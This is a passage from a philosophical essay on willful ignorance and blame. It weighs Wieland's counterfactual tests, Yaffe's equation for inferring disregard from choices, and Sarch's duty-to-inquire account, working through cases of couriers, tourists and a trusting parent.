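These lists of motives do not quite match, because most of Will's are motives for not asking, while Noah's are attitudes towards the act itself. If Will is lazy, laziness explains why he doesn't ask, but he presumably carries the weapons for the $2,000, as Noah does. To compare the two men, Wieland needs a measure that applies to the conduct of both. He proposes that a person is blameworthy for a wrongful act to the extent that it is due to disregard for others' interests, and he rejects Sarch's method of adding the blame for staying ignorant to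 the blame for the act.

That brings Wieland close to the reasons-based accounts, but he thinks "disregard" is too vague to settle the harder comparisons. He instead compares Will and Noah by what they would have done in other circumstances. We might normally look at how much effort each made to do the right thing, but that doesn't help here because both could have done it with little effort.

Under his Ignorance Counterfactual, the simpler of two tests, a person acts from a bad motive, and is blameworthy for his wrongful act, if and only if he would still have done it had he not been ignorant. Will, the tourist, has a bad motive if he would have carried the suitcase knowing that it held weapons. Another version of the test covers moral ignorance. For example, a Nazi conductor might keep working after learning where his passengers were going, but stop if he also understood that taking them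 there was wrong.

We often cannot be sure what someone would have done, but Wieland thinks people exaggerate this difficulty. If Will has turned down suspicious suitcases before, he would probably have turned down this one had he known about the weapons. If he failed to ask only because he was lazy, he would probably have behaved better had he known.

### Blame for a state of mind he never had

Sarch objects that a state of mind a person would have had in other circumstances did not produce what he actually did. Will carried the suitcase with a suspicion, so his blame cannot depend on whether he would also have been willing to carry it had he known. Sarch borrows a related objection from an earlier article by Simons, that punishing someone for what he would have done is punishing him for his character.

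Wieland replies that he blames Will for a motive that Will actually had. Will and Noah have different beliefs about the suitcase, but the same desire for easy money may have motivated them both. What Will would have done had he known merely correlates with that motive.

Wieland allows that what Will would have done might determine how bad his actual motive is, result from that motive, or be evidence of it, and he thinks his argument does not depend on which is right. But his reply does depend on it. If what Will would have done makes his motive bad, then his blame depends on things that never happened, as Sarch says. The reply works better if Will's greed explains both why he took the suitcase and why he would have taken it had he known. In that case the counterfactual is a symptom of his greed, and it could also be true of someone who was not greedy.

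The objection about character is harder to answer. Imagine a third tourist who believes he is carrying presents and has no reason to suspect otherwise. He too wants easy money, and he is greedy enough that he would have carried the weapons knowingly. As Wieland states it, the Ignorance Counterfactual implies that he acts from a bad motive and is blameworthy. But surely he only has a bad character, and this errand gave him no occasion to act on it. Wieland is discussing people who suspect something, so he could restrict the test to them. He would then have to explain why the suspicion matters, and the desire for money cannot explain it, because the third tourist has the same desire.

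### Smokey the Bear

Sarch also gives counterexamples. In one, Joe had traumatic encounters with people in bear costumes as a child, and now becomes irrationally angry whenever he sees a sign with Smokey the Bear, the cartoon bear who warns Americans about forest fires. If he saw a sign on the way to a barbecue in the park, he would leave his campfire burning, hoping to start a forest fire. He knows the signs get him into trouble, so he stares at his GPS as he drives through the gate and does not see any. But after the barbecue he is so full that he forgets to put out the fire, and the forest burns.

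Joe would still have left the fire burning if he had seen a sign, and he is responsible for not seeing one. But he is clearly not as bad as an arsonist. If anything, he deserves some credit for looking at his GPS.

Wieland has a good answer, which is that Joe's ignorance of the signs is irrelevant because they don't affect whether it is wrong to leave a fire burning. The relevant fact is that he has not put the fire out. If he had realised that, he would have gone back and put it out, so his motive is not bad on the Ignorance Counterfactual.

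A referee suggested to Wieland a revised case that avoids this answer. Joe has such painful memories of learning the rules of campfire safety that any thought of them enrages him. As before, he forgets the fire. But if he had been aware that he needed to put it out, he would have become so angry that he used the fire to burn down the park. This time Joe lacks the relevant knowledge, and he would have caused a forest fire even with it. Wieland accepts that the case refutes the Ignorance Counterfactual.

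The problem also arises when the agent is willfully ignorant, so pointing out that Joe is merely forgetful does not save the test. Suppose a courier leaves the compartment shut because of the rain. Had he seen the marijuana, he would have panicked about the gang that owned it and driven on out of terror. He would have done the same thing had he known, but terror played no part in what he actually did.

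### The overly trusting parent

The case of Patty, who drives a sealed crate for her son Charles, has two versions. In the original, they have recently reconciled after a long estrangement over his trouble with the law. When he asks her to take the crate across town to a friend, she thinks it might contain drugs, weapons or stolen property, and she strongly wants no part in anything illegal. After much agonising, she neither opens it nor asks him to, because she fears losing him for good. The police stop her on the way and find drugs.

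In the revised version, Patty is so anxious to keep her son's trust that she would have driven the crate even if he had told her about the drugs. He does not tell her, so her actions and state of mind are the same as before. On the Ignorance Counterfactual, she now acts from a bad motive. Sarch thinks this is the wrong result, since she never had to act with knowledge. Wieland agrees, because Patty still acts only out of concern for her relationship with Charles.

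The case is less clear than either of them suggests. The right comparison for the equal culpability thesis is between the revised Patty and a mother who knows about the drugs and drives them across town for the same reason. That mother also has a sympathetic motive, and many people would blame her less than an ordinary trafficker. So even if Patty's motive is not very bad, she could be just as blameworthy as that mother. Wieland gives up the test because Patty's motive is good. This counts against using the test to identify bad motives, but not against using it to tell whether two agents are equally blameworthy.

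Sarch's reason fits the comparison better. The revised Patty may care less about drug users than the original Patty does, but she does nothing that shows it. Whether the two deserve different amounts of blame depends on whether we blame people for how little they care or for how little care their actions show.

Wieland suggests that one could defend the Ignorance Counterfactual by letting it come in degrees. We could consider many situations in which Patty knows about the drugs, instead of asking whether she would have driven the crate had she known. If she finds another way to save the relationship in a significant portion of them, her motive is not so bad. But Sarch stipulated that she would have agreed to drive. If she refuses in most of the situations that resemble her own, the case is no longer his, and if she agrees in most of them, it is still a counterexample. Wieland does not rely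 on this reply and prefers a different test.

### If doing right had been easier

Wieland finally recommends the Difficulty Counterfactual, a test on which a person acts from a bad motive, and is blameworthy for a wrongful act, to the extent that he would have done it even if doing the right thing had been easier. Kirfel and colleagues, however, cite Wieland among those who require that the willfully ignorant person would have acted the same way had he known.

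Wieland takes this idea from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who also applies it to praise. In Arpaly's view, a philanthropist who would give even if she had far less money is more praiseworthy than one who gives only in favourable conditions. Wieland makes the corresponding claim about blame, that someone who does wrong only when it is hard to do right has better motives than someone who would do wrong in any case.

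This gives the result he wants for both versions of Patty. If she and Charles had no trust problems, she could refuse the crate without losing him, and she would. The test also distinguishes some versions of Noah. A Noah who is too weak to quit his job on the trains would have quit if quitting had been easier, while a Noah who wants to do wrong would have stayed even then.

Wieland proposes, roughly, to compare two people's motives by counting the easier situations in which each would do the right thing. The person who would do so in fewer situations has the worse motive, and if the number is the same, their motives are equally bad. Will and Noah are then equally blameworthy, whatever each knew.

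We can describe as many easier situations as we like, so a count means little until someone specifies which situations to include and how much each matters. Some of Wieland's choices are odd. He asks whether Patty would still have transported the drugs if her son were not a drug dealer, but then there would presumably have been no drugs in the crate. He also imagines the conductor without a dictatorial regime, but then there would hardly have been any trains to the camps. The version of Patty's case in which mother and son trust each other is better, because it removes the pressure on her without changing what is in the crate.

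The revised Joe case is also a problem for the new test. Whether we make it easier for him to remember the fire by giving him a reminder or a smaller lunch, the thought of it would enrage him and he would burn down the park. He would still cause a forest fire, so his motive looks bad on the new test for the same accidental reason as on the old one.

The two tests can also disagree about a willfully ignorant person. Suppose Will carries suspicious suitcases for amusement and would do so even if refusing were easier. He would be horrified to find weapons in one, though, and would never knowingly carry them. On the Difficulty Counterfactual, he may be as bad as a Noah who carries weapons whether or not he needs the money. On the Ignorance Counterfactual, his motive is not bad. Wieland allows that one could use both tests, each as a sufficient condition for a bad motive. Will's motive would then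 be bad, but we still would not know whether it was as bad as Noah's.

### Whether a robust act has a bad motive

Both tests measure robustness, the extent to which a person would still do wrong if his knowledge or the difficulty of doing right changed. Robustness is often good evidence about motives. Wieland suggests that many drug dealers would not have turned to crime in better circumstances. This is a reason to think less badly of them than of a tourist who takes the suitcase without needing the money. But it applies to a poor dealer whether or not he has looked in the bag, so it does little to explain how ignorance could be as blameworthy as knowledge.

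An act can also be fragile even if its motive is bad. Wieland imagines that Will the flyer's friends are climate activists who throw wonderful parties in his own city, which makes it easier for him to do right. Will would then stay at home, and according to the Difficulty Counterfactual his motive for flying is less bad. But if he stays only because he enjoys the parties more than flying, he cares no more than before about the people climate change will harm.

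An act can also be robust when its motive is fairly good. One of Wieland's Noahs knows that the suitcase contains weapons but believes that people will use them for security. If he believes this sincerely, he will carry the suitcase however easy it is to refuse. A Noah who carries it only for the money might quit at once for a better-paid job, so by the test his motive is less bad. Yet most people would judge him more harshly, because he gives no thought to the people the weapons might kill. Wieland's account starts from this disregard for the interests of others, but his tests do not reliably measure it.

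## Giving the harm as little weight as a knowing wrongdoer does

Gideon Yaffe tries to measure disregard for others from a person's choices. In *The Point of Mens Rea* (2018), he uses this method to defend the courts' practice of convicting willfully ignorant defendants of crimes that require knowledge. He argues that someone who fails to inquire can show exactly as much disregard as someone who acts knowingly.

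Yaffe had already explained in *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012) why this practice is puzzling. A state of mind normally counts against someone because of what it shows about him when he acts, however he came to have it. A thief who knows that a suitcase belongs to somebody else is no less blameworthy for having learned it by accident. So it is unclear why it should matter whether a courier chose his ignorance. Yaffe answers in the later article that refusing to look is also a choice, from which we can infer how much weight the courier gives to other people.

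### Working back from a choice to a weight

Yaffe assumes that a person does something only if he values it more than the alternative. In simplified form, his equation is:

value of the act = expected benefit to the agent − a × s × expected harm to others

We calculate the expected benefit and harm by multiplying each by its probability. The probabilities that matter are those that guide the agent's conduct, which may differ from those he would state. Yaffe suggests that someone who is twice as reluctant to reach into one dark hole as into another treats a spider bite as twice as likely in the first, even if he says the chances are the same. Yaffe uses "harm" as shorthand for violating an interest that the law protects, so importing 350 pounds of marijuana counts as a harm even if nobody suffers from it.

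*a* stands for attention and runs from 0, for someone who gives the harm no thought, to 1, for someone who is fully aware of it. *s* stands for social preference, the weight the agent gives to others' interests relative to his own. An agent with an *s* of 0 ignores others' interests, and one with an *s* of 1 counts them equally with his own. A parent's *s* toward his child might be 2. A low *s* can mean that the agent sees no reason to avoid harming others, sees a reason but gives it too little weight, or weighs it properly but fails to respond to it when he decides.

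We cannot observe *s* directly, but a courier who drives the car must value driving more than refusing, and only some values of *s* are consistent with that. Yaffe applies a principle of lenity, under which we assume that a person's concern for others is as close to what it should be as his conduct reasonably allows. We therefore give the courier the highest *s* that fits what he did. He is culpable if even that figure is below the minimum that people owe each other. Yaffe does not say what the minimum is, though he sets it at 0.75 in one illustration.

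He admits that care for others may not fit on a numerical scale, and that we may not be able to add one person's thrill to another's property damage. But he thinks his equation can be useful, as a map can be useful although the world is not made of paper.

### The courier who looked and the courier who could not

Suppose driving the car is worth 10 units to the courier, the marijuana would do 100 units of harm, and he is sure of his pay. He is also fully aware of the possible harm, so *a* is 1 and drops out.

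If he has opened the compartment and seen the marijuana, he is certain of the harm. He drives only if 10 − 100*s* is greater than 0, so *s*, the weight he gives the harm, must be below 0.10. This means he would rather gain one unit for himself than spare other people ten. In general, the limit is B/H, where B is the benefit and H is the harm.

If the compartment is welded shut and the courier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it holds marijuana, the expected harm is 20, so he drives if 10 − 20*s* is greater than 0. His *s* could be anything below 0.50 (in general, below B/(pH), where p is the probability he gives to the harm). He might be just as callous as the courier who looked, but his conduct is also consistent with caring nearly half as much about others as about himself, and lenity requires us to assume that he does. Yaffe uses this to explain why knowledge is worse than recklessness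 when everything else is equal.

### Refusing a free look

In what Yaffe calls the core case, checking is no burden and always gives the right answer. The courier does not look because he might find the marijuana, in which case he would give up the job. Sarch suggests that he might lose his nerve or give in to his conscience.

If the courier drives without looking, the value to him is 10 − 20*s*, as it was with the welded compartment. If he looks, there is an 80 percent chance that he finds nothing and earns his 10 units, and a 20 percent chance that he finds marijuana and earns nothing. No harm follows in either event, so looking is worth 8. He prefers not to look only if 10 − 20*s* is greater than 8, which again puts his *s* below 0.10. In symbols:

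B − spH > (1 − p)B, and therefore s < B/H

This is the same limit as for the courier who saw the marijuana. Refusing to look makes a difference only if the marijuana is there, and then the courier gains 10 units and others lose 100. The knowing courier accepts the same exchange.

Sarch adds that the result holds even if the agent is certain that the act will also do some other harm. An arsonist who doesn't know whether anyone is inside a building still knows that he will destroy the owner's property. If that harm counts for another 25 units, the limit is 10/125, or 0.08, both for an arsonist who knows that someone is inside and for one who refuses a free look.

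The formula no longer includes the strength of the suspicion. Suppose Husak and Callender's tourists could have opened their suitcases without any burden, but left them shut for fear of having to turn down the job. The limit would be the same whether they put the chance of drugs at 90 percent, 30 percent or 5 percent. At 5 percent, the expected harm is only 5 units, less than the courier's benefit, so he might be justified in driving if he had no way to look. But if he can look just as easily as the tourists could, refusing still shows an *s* below 0.10. This seems right, because a small risk that is worth taking when nobody can avoid it may be inexcusable when a quick look would remove it.

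It would also spare courts a difficult estimate, because in the core case they need not determine how likely the defendant thought the harm was. Yaffe points out that when this probability is low, a small error in estimating it makes a large difference to *s*. If an act brings someone 1 unit of benefit and risks 101 units of harm, the limit on *s* is 0.99 if he put the risk at 1 percent, but about 0.50 if he put it at 2 percent. Yaffe uses this to defend the requirement that a reckless person be aware of a *substantial* risk.

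Yaffe also concludes that an agent with no duty to inquire can be as culpable as one who knows, since we can explain his refusal to inquire as a way to protect his benefit. Sarch disagrees, and his own account depends on such a duty.

### When looking costs something

Almost every real check takes some effort. Suppose the latch is stiff and opening it takes the courier 1 unit of effort. Looking is now worth 7 instead of 8, so he prefers not to look if 10 − 20*s* is greater than 7, which means his *s* is below 0.15. If looking takes Q units of effort, the limit on *s* is B/H + Q/(pH). At 8 units, the limit reaches 0.50, the same as for the courier who could not look. It stays at 0.50 if the check takes more effort than that, because we still know that he preferred driving to turning down the job.

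Sarch objects that Yaffe has therefore not proved that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when inquiry is a burden. Someone with an *s* of 0.14 could refuse to inquire but would not act as the knowing courier does. Sarch calls this a technical problem because he expects many real people who skip a check that would burden them little to have a very low *s*.

Yaffe had anticipated the objection with an example in which inquiry costs $5, the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance of harm, and the harm would be $1,000. He asks whether someone who did the act knowingly would be less culpable if he did it partly to avoid paying five cents, a figure Yaffe gets from $5/($1,000 × 0.1), and answers no. Sarch replies that even a small saving raises the limit slightly.

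The saving is larger than Yaffe suggests. Dividing dollars by dollars gives a ratio, so the result is five cents for every dollar of harm, or $50 on $1,000. We can see this by rewriting the limit as (B + Q/p)/H. Someone who saves Q by skipping a check is like a knowing wrongdoer who gains an extra Q/p from his act. At a 10 percent chance of harm, he would have to make ten checks on average to prevent the harm once. The courier with the stiff latch is like a knowing courier who earns 15 units instead of 10.

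Yaffe's answer still seems right in his own example. If someone knowingly does $1,000 of damage, it hardly matters whether he gains $100 or $150. But at a suspicion of 1 percent, the same $5 check would correspond to an extra gain of $500, and at 0.1 percent to $5,000. So the strength of the suspicion matters a great deal when the check costs money, though it made no difference when the check was free. This is a good reason not to call someone willfully ignorant merely because he could have checked cheaply, since whether a check is cheap enough depends on how likely it is to find anything.

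Inquiry can also harm other people. Hellman's pain doctor, in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, would damage his patients' trust by investigating them. Yaffe agrees with her that people who have an obligation not to inquire are less culpable than those who know, and he thinks his account can explain why. One way to do this is to multiply the harm done by the investigation by *s*, as before, and subtract the result from the value of looking. With the courier's figures, if an investigation would do 10 units of harm to patients, then refusing to investigate shows only that the doctor's *s* is below 0.20. If it would do 20 units, as much as the expected harm from the drugs, refusing is consistent with any value of *s* and so is no evidence against him. He still has to justify writing the prescription, but not his failure to investigate.

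### Checks that make mistakes

A check can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Yaffe reports the surprising result that only false alarms keep a refusal to inquire from adding as much to culpability as knowledge does.

Suppose the courier has a free electronic sniffer that misses a quarter of the cars with marijuana but never gives a false alarm. If he uses it, he has an 80 percent chance of a clean car and a 5 percent chance of driving off with marijuana that it missed. The value of using it is therefore 8 + 0.05 × (10 − 100*s*), or 8.5 − 5*s*. He prefers driving without checking, which is worth 10 − 20*s*, only if his *s* is below 0.10, as before. The missed cases make no difference because he would drive in them whether or not he used the sniffer.

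Now suppose that the sniffer finds all the marijuana but also gives an alarm for one clean car in ten, and that the courier would turn down the job after any alarm. His chance of earning the 10 units falls from 80 to 72 percent, so using the sniffer is worth 7.2. Preferring 10 − 20*s* to 7.2 shows only that his *s* is below 0.14. If f is the proportion of clean cars that set off the alarm, the limit is:

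s < (B/H) × (1 + f(1 − p)/p)

The courier now has a fairly innocent reason to refuse to use the sniffer, because a false alarm might cost him his pay when driving would have harmed nobody. If the sniffer gave an alarm for every car, the limit would be 0.50, the same as if he could not check at all.

Yaffe's result about missed problems holds only for a check with no other defects, because missed problems do matter when combined with false alarms or costs. If the sniffer gives an alarm for one clean car in ten, also missing half the marijuana raises the limit from 0.14 to 0.18. If it has no false alarms but costs 1 unit to use, missing half raises the limit from 0.15 to 0.20, since the courier would have to use it twice as often to prevent the same harm.

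### The arsonist who earns more

Sarch's next objection applies to knowing wrongdoers too. One arsonist accepts $1,000 to burn down a building with a person inside, and another accepts $2,000 for the same job. The limit, B/H, is twice as high for the second arsonist, so he counts as less culpable. But the criminal law usually ignores motives in deciding guilt, and it doesn't treat a high fee as a partial excuse for murder.

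Yaffe's result makes some sense, because a person who will kill for very little shows more contempt for his victim than we can infer from someone who was paid a fortune. We do not know whether the second arsonist would have refused $1,000, but lenity requires us to allow that he might have. Yaffe could leave this difference to sentencing, where Sarch grants that motives may matter. Sarch also grants that Yaffe could say the law is mistaken, but he thinks an account that fits the law is better, other things being equal.

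The objection does little to weaken Yaffe's comparison between ignorance and knowledge, because the equal culpability thesis compares people who are otherwise alike. An arsonist who earns $2,000 and refuses a free look has the same limit as one who earns $2,000 and knows that someone is inside. The objection also helps Yaffe with the costly check. If the law treats a knowing wrongdoer who gains 10 units the same as one who gains 15, it has little basis for treating the ignorant courier differently because skipping a 1-unit check makes the courier resemble the one who gains 15.

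Sarch considers amending the model to count only benefits that the law recognises. No fee gives anyone a legal reason to burn a person to death, so B would be 0 for both arsonists. But then their *s* would have to be below 0, which would mean they were willing to pay to kill someone. He also tries giving the fee a very small weight, such as 0.001. That avoids negative values, but doubling the fee still doubles the limit on *s*.

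Self-defence is also a problem for Yaffe's equation. In Sarch's example, a person kills an attacker, which counts as 500 units of harm, to stop the attacker from breaking his leg, which counts as 300. The law allows this if it is the only way to protect himself. Yet under the equation his *s* is below 300/500, or 0.60, so he seems to care too little about his attacker. If we exclude the attacker's death because the law permits it, we have to divide 300 by 0. If we instead multiply the harm of the death by 0.001, the upper limit on *s* becomes 600, which clears him, but Sarch knows of no principle for choosing such a number. The equation needs an account of which interests the law protects in which situations, and that account cannot come from the equation itself.

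### Why refuse free information?

Yaffe's proof faces a more basic difficulty in the core case, where Sarch accepts it. The courier would turn down the job if he found the marijuana. If he weighs his own interests and other people's in the same way before and after looking, then 10 − 100*s* is less than 0, so his *s* is above 0.10. But his refusal to look is supposed to show that it is below 0.10.

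This table compares his options at different values of *s*, assuming that *s* stays the same and that looking is free:

| s | Value of driving without looking | Value of looking first | What he does if he finds marijuana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 9 | drives |
| 0.10 | 8 | 8 | either |
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | refuses the job |

At 0.30 the courier would rather look, because he might otherwise cause a harm he wants to avoid. At 0.05 he would drive whatever he found, so he has no reason either to look or to avoid looking. No value of *s* makes him prefer ignorance. This is an instance of a familiar result in decision theory, that someone who maximises expected value with stable preferences never expects to lose by receiving free information before he acts. The courier in the core case therefore needs some further reason not to look.

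One possible reason is that he expects a change of heart. Suppose his *s* is 0.05 now, but he expects it to rise to 0.30 if he sees the marijuana. Looking is then worth 8 to him, because it would lead him to turn down a job he now wants to do. Driving without looking is worth 9, so he keeps the compartment shut to prevent his conscience from stopping him. Yaffe's description of the core case, in which the discovery would "prompt him to refrain", allows for this, and Sarch explicitly mentions being overcome by conscience. The limit of 0.10 applies to the courier's weights when he decides not to look.

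But a change in attention could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the courier's *s* is 0.30 throughout, but the harm seems remote until he sees the packages, so *a* is only 0.25 beforehand. He then values driving without looking at 10 − (0.25 × 0.30 × 20), or 8.5, more than the 8 he expects from looking. If he did look, *a* would rise to 1 and he would refuse the job. His conduct at that level of attention is compatible with any *s* below 0.40. Lenity seems to require this more charitable explanation, unless there is evidence that he was thinking hard about the harm when he decided not to look.

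Yaffe could answer that attention is a sign of caring. He observes that a doting parent is more vividly aware of the risk that his own child will fall off a jungle gym than of the same risk to other children. So a courier who hardly thinks about the people he may harm probably doesn't care much about them. But Yaffe calls low attention a defeasible sign of not caring, and many people who care about a harm find it easier to ignore when they haven't seen it.

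Knowledge can also be unpleasant. Suppose that the courier's *s* stays at 0.20 and that finding the marijuana would cause him 20 units of distress, whatever he did next. Looking is then worth 8 − (0.2 × 20), or 4, while driving without looking is worth 6. He refuses to look, although he would turn down the job if he knew. Someone whom the truth would distress this much might have any *s* below 0.30. A courier who has already seen the marijuana cannot escape the distress by driving, so his limit is still 0.10. The two are therefore not equally culpable on Yaffe's own measure, even though lifting the latch takes no effort. Wieland's train conductor who cannot face the truth may be such a person.

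Fear of liability works differently. Suppose the courier expects a penalty worth 8 units if he knowingly carries marijuana, and none if he carries it in ignorance or refuses the job. With an *s* of 0.05, driving after finding the marijuana would be worth 10 − 5 − 8, or −3, so he would stop. Looking is therefore worth 8 and driving without looking is worth 9, so he stays ignorant. He would stop if he knew, but only for his own sake. Someone with an *s* of 0.30 would want to look despite the penalty, since he would turn down the job anyway if he found marijuana, and so avoid the penalty. So if a person refuses a free check to avoid liability, his *s* must be below 0.10. Husak and Callender did not explain this role of the deniability motive. The motive need not be bad in itself, but it would not keep a person from looking if he cared enough to stop for other people's sake.

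The penalty has this effect because it depends on what the courier believes. Parameswaran (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, models a person who is liable only if his act is harmful and he thought this sufficiently likely. Applying this to the courier, suppose he is liable only if he puts the chance of marijuana at 50 percent or more, and that the penalty, after allowing for the chance that he escapes detection, amounts to a loss of 20. Even if he cares nothing for others, he would not drive after finding marijuana, so looking is worth 8. At a suspicion of 20 percent he is not liable, so driving without looking is worth the full 10.

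Courts can remove this advantage by treating the courier as if he had looked and found the marijuana. He then faces the penalty whenever the marijuana is there, which lowers the value of driving without looking to 10 − (0.2 × 20), or 6, so he now prefers to look. Parameswaran finds that such a rule, combined with a suitable recklessness standard, leads almost everyone to acquire information when doing so benefits society on balance, and to act efficiently. For some elements of crimes, *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* instead recommends strict liability, which punishes people whatever they believed. It argues that strict liability is especially useful where offenders lose almost nothing by being ignorant, as with the age of a customer buying alcohol.

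These arguments are about incentives, so they could justify punishing a willfully ignorant courier as if he knew, even if he deserved less blame. But they also show that a perfectly consistent person can have a reason to avoid free information. Yaffe's equation does not provide such a reason unless something is added to it.

### The lawyer who would have resigned

Yaffe focuses mainly on people who would *not* have gone ahead had they known, and he concludes that they are as culpable as people who know. The counterfactual approach that Sarch attributes to Luban seems to imply the opposite about them, including the frightened lawyer who would have resigned if he had read the letter.

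Yaffe and Luban disagree less than this suggests. If a person's weights are stable and checking has no drawbacks, he has no good reason to skip the check unless he would have gone ahead anyway. If he skips it, his *s* is therefore at most B/H, and Yaffe and Luban can both treat him as equal to a knowing wrongdoer. They can disagree only about someone who has one of the further reasons to stay ignorant.

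As with Patty, the comparison must be with someone who acts knowingly under the same pressure. Suppose closing the loan would save the frightened lawyer's firm, a large benefit to him of, say, 60 units against 100 units of harm. Yaffe's limit on his *s* is then 0.60, which makes him equal to a lawyer who knowingly helps with the fraud to save his firm, but not to one who knowingly helps for a small fee.

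The remaining disagreement depends on why he would have resigned. Perhaps he would have resigned only because he could go to prison for helping knowingly. Then his willingness to stop does him no credit, since it shows no concern for the lenders his clients are cheating. Yaffe's verdict is right about him, and the counterfactual approach is too lenient. But perhaps the letter would have made the lenders' losses vivid to him for the first time, and he would have resigned because he couldn't bear to add to them. Then he does care about them to some extent, though he avoided finding out how much. If we apply Yaffe's own principle of lenity, we should be more reluctant to rank him with a lawyer who read the whole letter and closed the loan.

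## Failing to find out what one should

Yaffe's and Luban's accounts both depend on how much the frightened lawyer really cared about the lenders. Sarch wants criminal courts to ask the narrower question of how little care for the lenders his conduct showed. Sarch also counts two failings where Yaffe looks for a single low weight. The lawyer refused a letter he should have read, and then he closed a loan he suspected was fraudulent. On Sarch's account, the blame for not finding out adds to the blame for acting recklessly, and the total is sometimes as great as the blame for acting with knowledge.

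### How little care an act shows

Criminal courts do not punish people merely for having bad attitudes. One possible justification is that it is hard to prove what somebody thinks. Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, argues that such practical reasons cannot justify a commitment never to punish bad attitudes alone. He finds it more promising to say that an attitude cannot make a person criminally culpable unless he shows it in his conduct.

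Suppose a woman steals a car from a man she hates, and would do much worse to him if she could get away with it. A perfectly law-abiding person would give a weight of 1 to the reasons for taking the car and 10 to the reasons against. The thief gives them 20 and 2. Her errors of 19 and 8 add up to 27. Sarch thinks this total overstates how culpable she is, because she only stole a car. He instead looks for the smallest error that would lead an otherwise law-abiding person to steal it. If weights change in steps of 0.1, raising the weight of the reasons for the theft from 1 to 10.1 is enough. The theft therefore shows 9.1 units of disregard.

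Another of Sarch's thieves, Jane, steals in anguish. She gives the reasons against the theft their full weight of 10, but she gives her reasons for it a weight of 10.1. Her theft also shows 9.1 units of disregard, so she is as culpable as the woman who stole out of hatred. The legal philosopher Alec Walen objected that a theory with this result is really about how wrong an act is, since it largely ignores the quality of the wrongdoer's will. Sarch replies that he never attributes more ill will to people than they had. He also requires that the act came about partly because something that should have kept the person from crime, such as concern for others or fear of punishment, failed. This answers the charge that he ignores the will, but Jane and the hateful thief are still equally culpable. Sarch accepts that because, like Yaffe, he thinks courts should interpret a citizen's conduct as charitably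 as the facts allow.

Walen's objection also led Sarch to extend the theory to people who act under threat. In his example, a gang threatens to kidnap and hurt the daughter of a scientist, Alina Johnson, unless she steals enriched uranium from her laboratory. Suppose a perfectly law-abiding person would weigh the reasons for obeying the gang at 20 and the reasons against at 50. By the original method, Alina's theft shows 30.1 units of disregard. Sarch now compares her with a person of reasonable firmness who faces the same threat. If that person would also give in, the theft shows no disregard. The theory would presumably make the same allowance for a courier who leaves the compartment shut because the stranger has threatened to shoot him if he looks.

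The theory leaves out most motives because it uses the weights that the law properly gives to reasons, not those the offender gives them. The size of an arsonist's fee therefore makes no difference to his culpability. Sarch's method also avoids the division by zero that self-defence caused in Yaffe's equation, because it subtracts instead. If the attacker's death counts for nothing and the defender's leg for 300, the defender had more reason to act than not to, so he shows no disregard.

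Webster (2021), in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, doubts that this charity is consistent with Sarch's claim that criminal culpability resembles ordinary moral blame. Sarch justifies the charity by appealing to the state's superior power. But if there is a fact about how much disregard an act shows, the state's power cannot change it. If there is no such fact, the figure of 9.1 is a legal convention, and it is unclear why it should have the authority of moral blame. This is a serious problem for the theory as a whole, but it matters less for comparing two couriers, as long as we apply the same convention to both.

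### The duty to inquire

Sarch thinks that someone who plans an act he suspects will harm others has a weighty reason to use reasonably available means to find out whether it will. Sarch calls this a duty in a weak sense, because other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if inquiring would be too harmful or burdensome. Yaffe denies that equal culpability depends on such a duty, but Sarch thinks they agree in substance, because if failing to inquire would make a person more culpable, then that person has at least some reason to inquire.

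Sarch imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects, correctly, that its cars emit more carbon dioxide than the law permits and that middle managers are doctoring the tests. His advisers offer to run a large internal investigation. He tells them not to, because the money should go to finishing a fancy new headquarters. He also orders them never to mention the matter again and to avoid discussing it with engineers or scientists who might know something.

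This is a bad failure to inquire. The executive only had to say yes to his advisers. He let that opportunity pass, and his orders also kept people from telling him later. He preferred a grander office to finding out whether his company was committing fraud. The one thing in his favour is that large investigations are expensive. He would have had even less excuse if he could have settled the matter by reading a single test report.

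The duty may cover too many people. Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, points out that if someone plans an act that will be a reckless crime in any case, it is probably never reasonable for him to go ahead without finding out more. He asks whether we must treat an arsonist as knowing that someone is inside a building unless he has meticulously checked every room. Sarch can answer that a breach of the duty suffices only if it is bad enough.

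### How bad the failure has to be

This requirement distinguishes Sarch's restricted equal culpability thesis from the unrestricted one. Both compare two people who differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The restricted thesis holds that the ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows, but it covers only ignorance that, in the wording Webster quotes, "involves a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself".

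Taken alone, the thesis is close to a tautology. If a breach is "sufficiently" culpable when it makes up the difference in culpability between recklessness and knowledge, then anyone who commits such a breach is by definition as culpable as someone who knows. We have to measure how culpable a breach is to learn who meets that condition.

We can try this with the courier whose load would do 100 units of harm. Suppose that his fee counts for nothing as a reason to carry drugs, and that looking takes no effort. Suppose also that the reason to look is as strong as the harm that looking can be expected to prevent. Sarch's account does not commit him to these assumptions, but they are natural ones to start with. A courier who has seen the marijuana shows 100 units of disregard. The others score as follows:

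| Suspicion | Blame for driving | Blame for not looking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The courier's total blame is 2*pH*, where *p* is the probability of harm and *H* is the amount of harm, so it reaches *H* only if he thought the chance was at least 50 percent. The effort of looking reduces this total. If looking takes 20 units of effort and the law counts that effort in his favour, a courier with a 20 percent suspicion gets no extra blame for not looking.

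This is very different from Yaffe's result, in which the strength of the suspicion makes no difference when checking would be no burden. On these figures, a tourist who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his suitcase contains drugs scores 60, which is well short of knowledge. That fits Sarch's view that courts should apply the doctrine more narrowly. It also supports the view that Husak and Callender's third tourist was merely reckless.

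The last row is hard to believe. A courier who is 90 percent sure and refuses to look may be as bad as one who has looked, but surely he is not almost twice as bad. Sarch's thesis allows this result because it is worded "at least as culpable", but nothing about the courier explains it. Perhaps the duty to inquire should have less weight than it has in the figures, or perhaps much of the blame for not looking has already been counted as blame for driving.

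### Reasons he had and reasons that moved him

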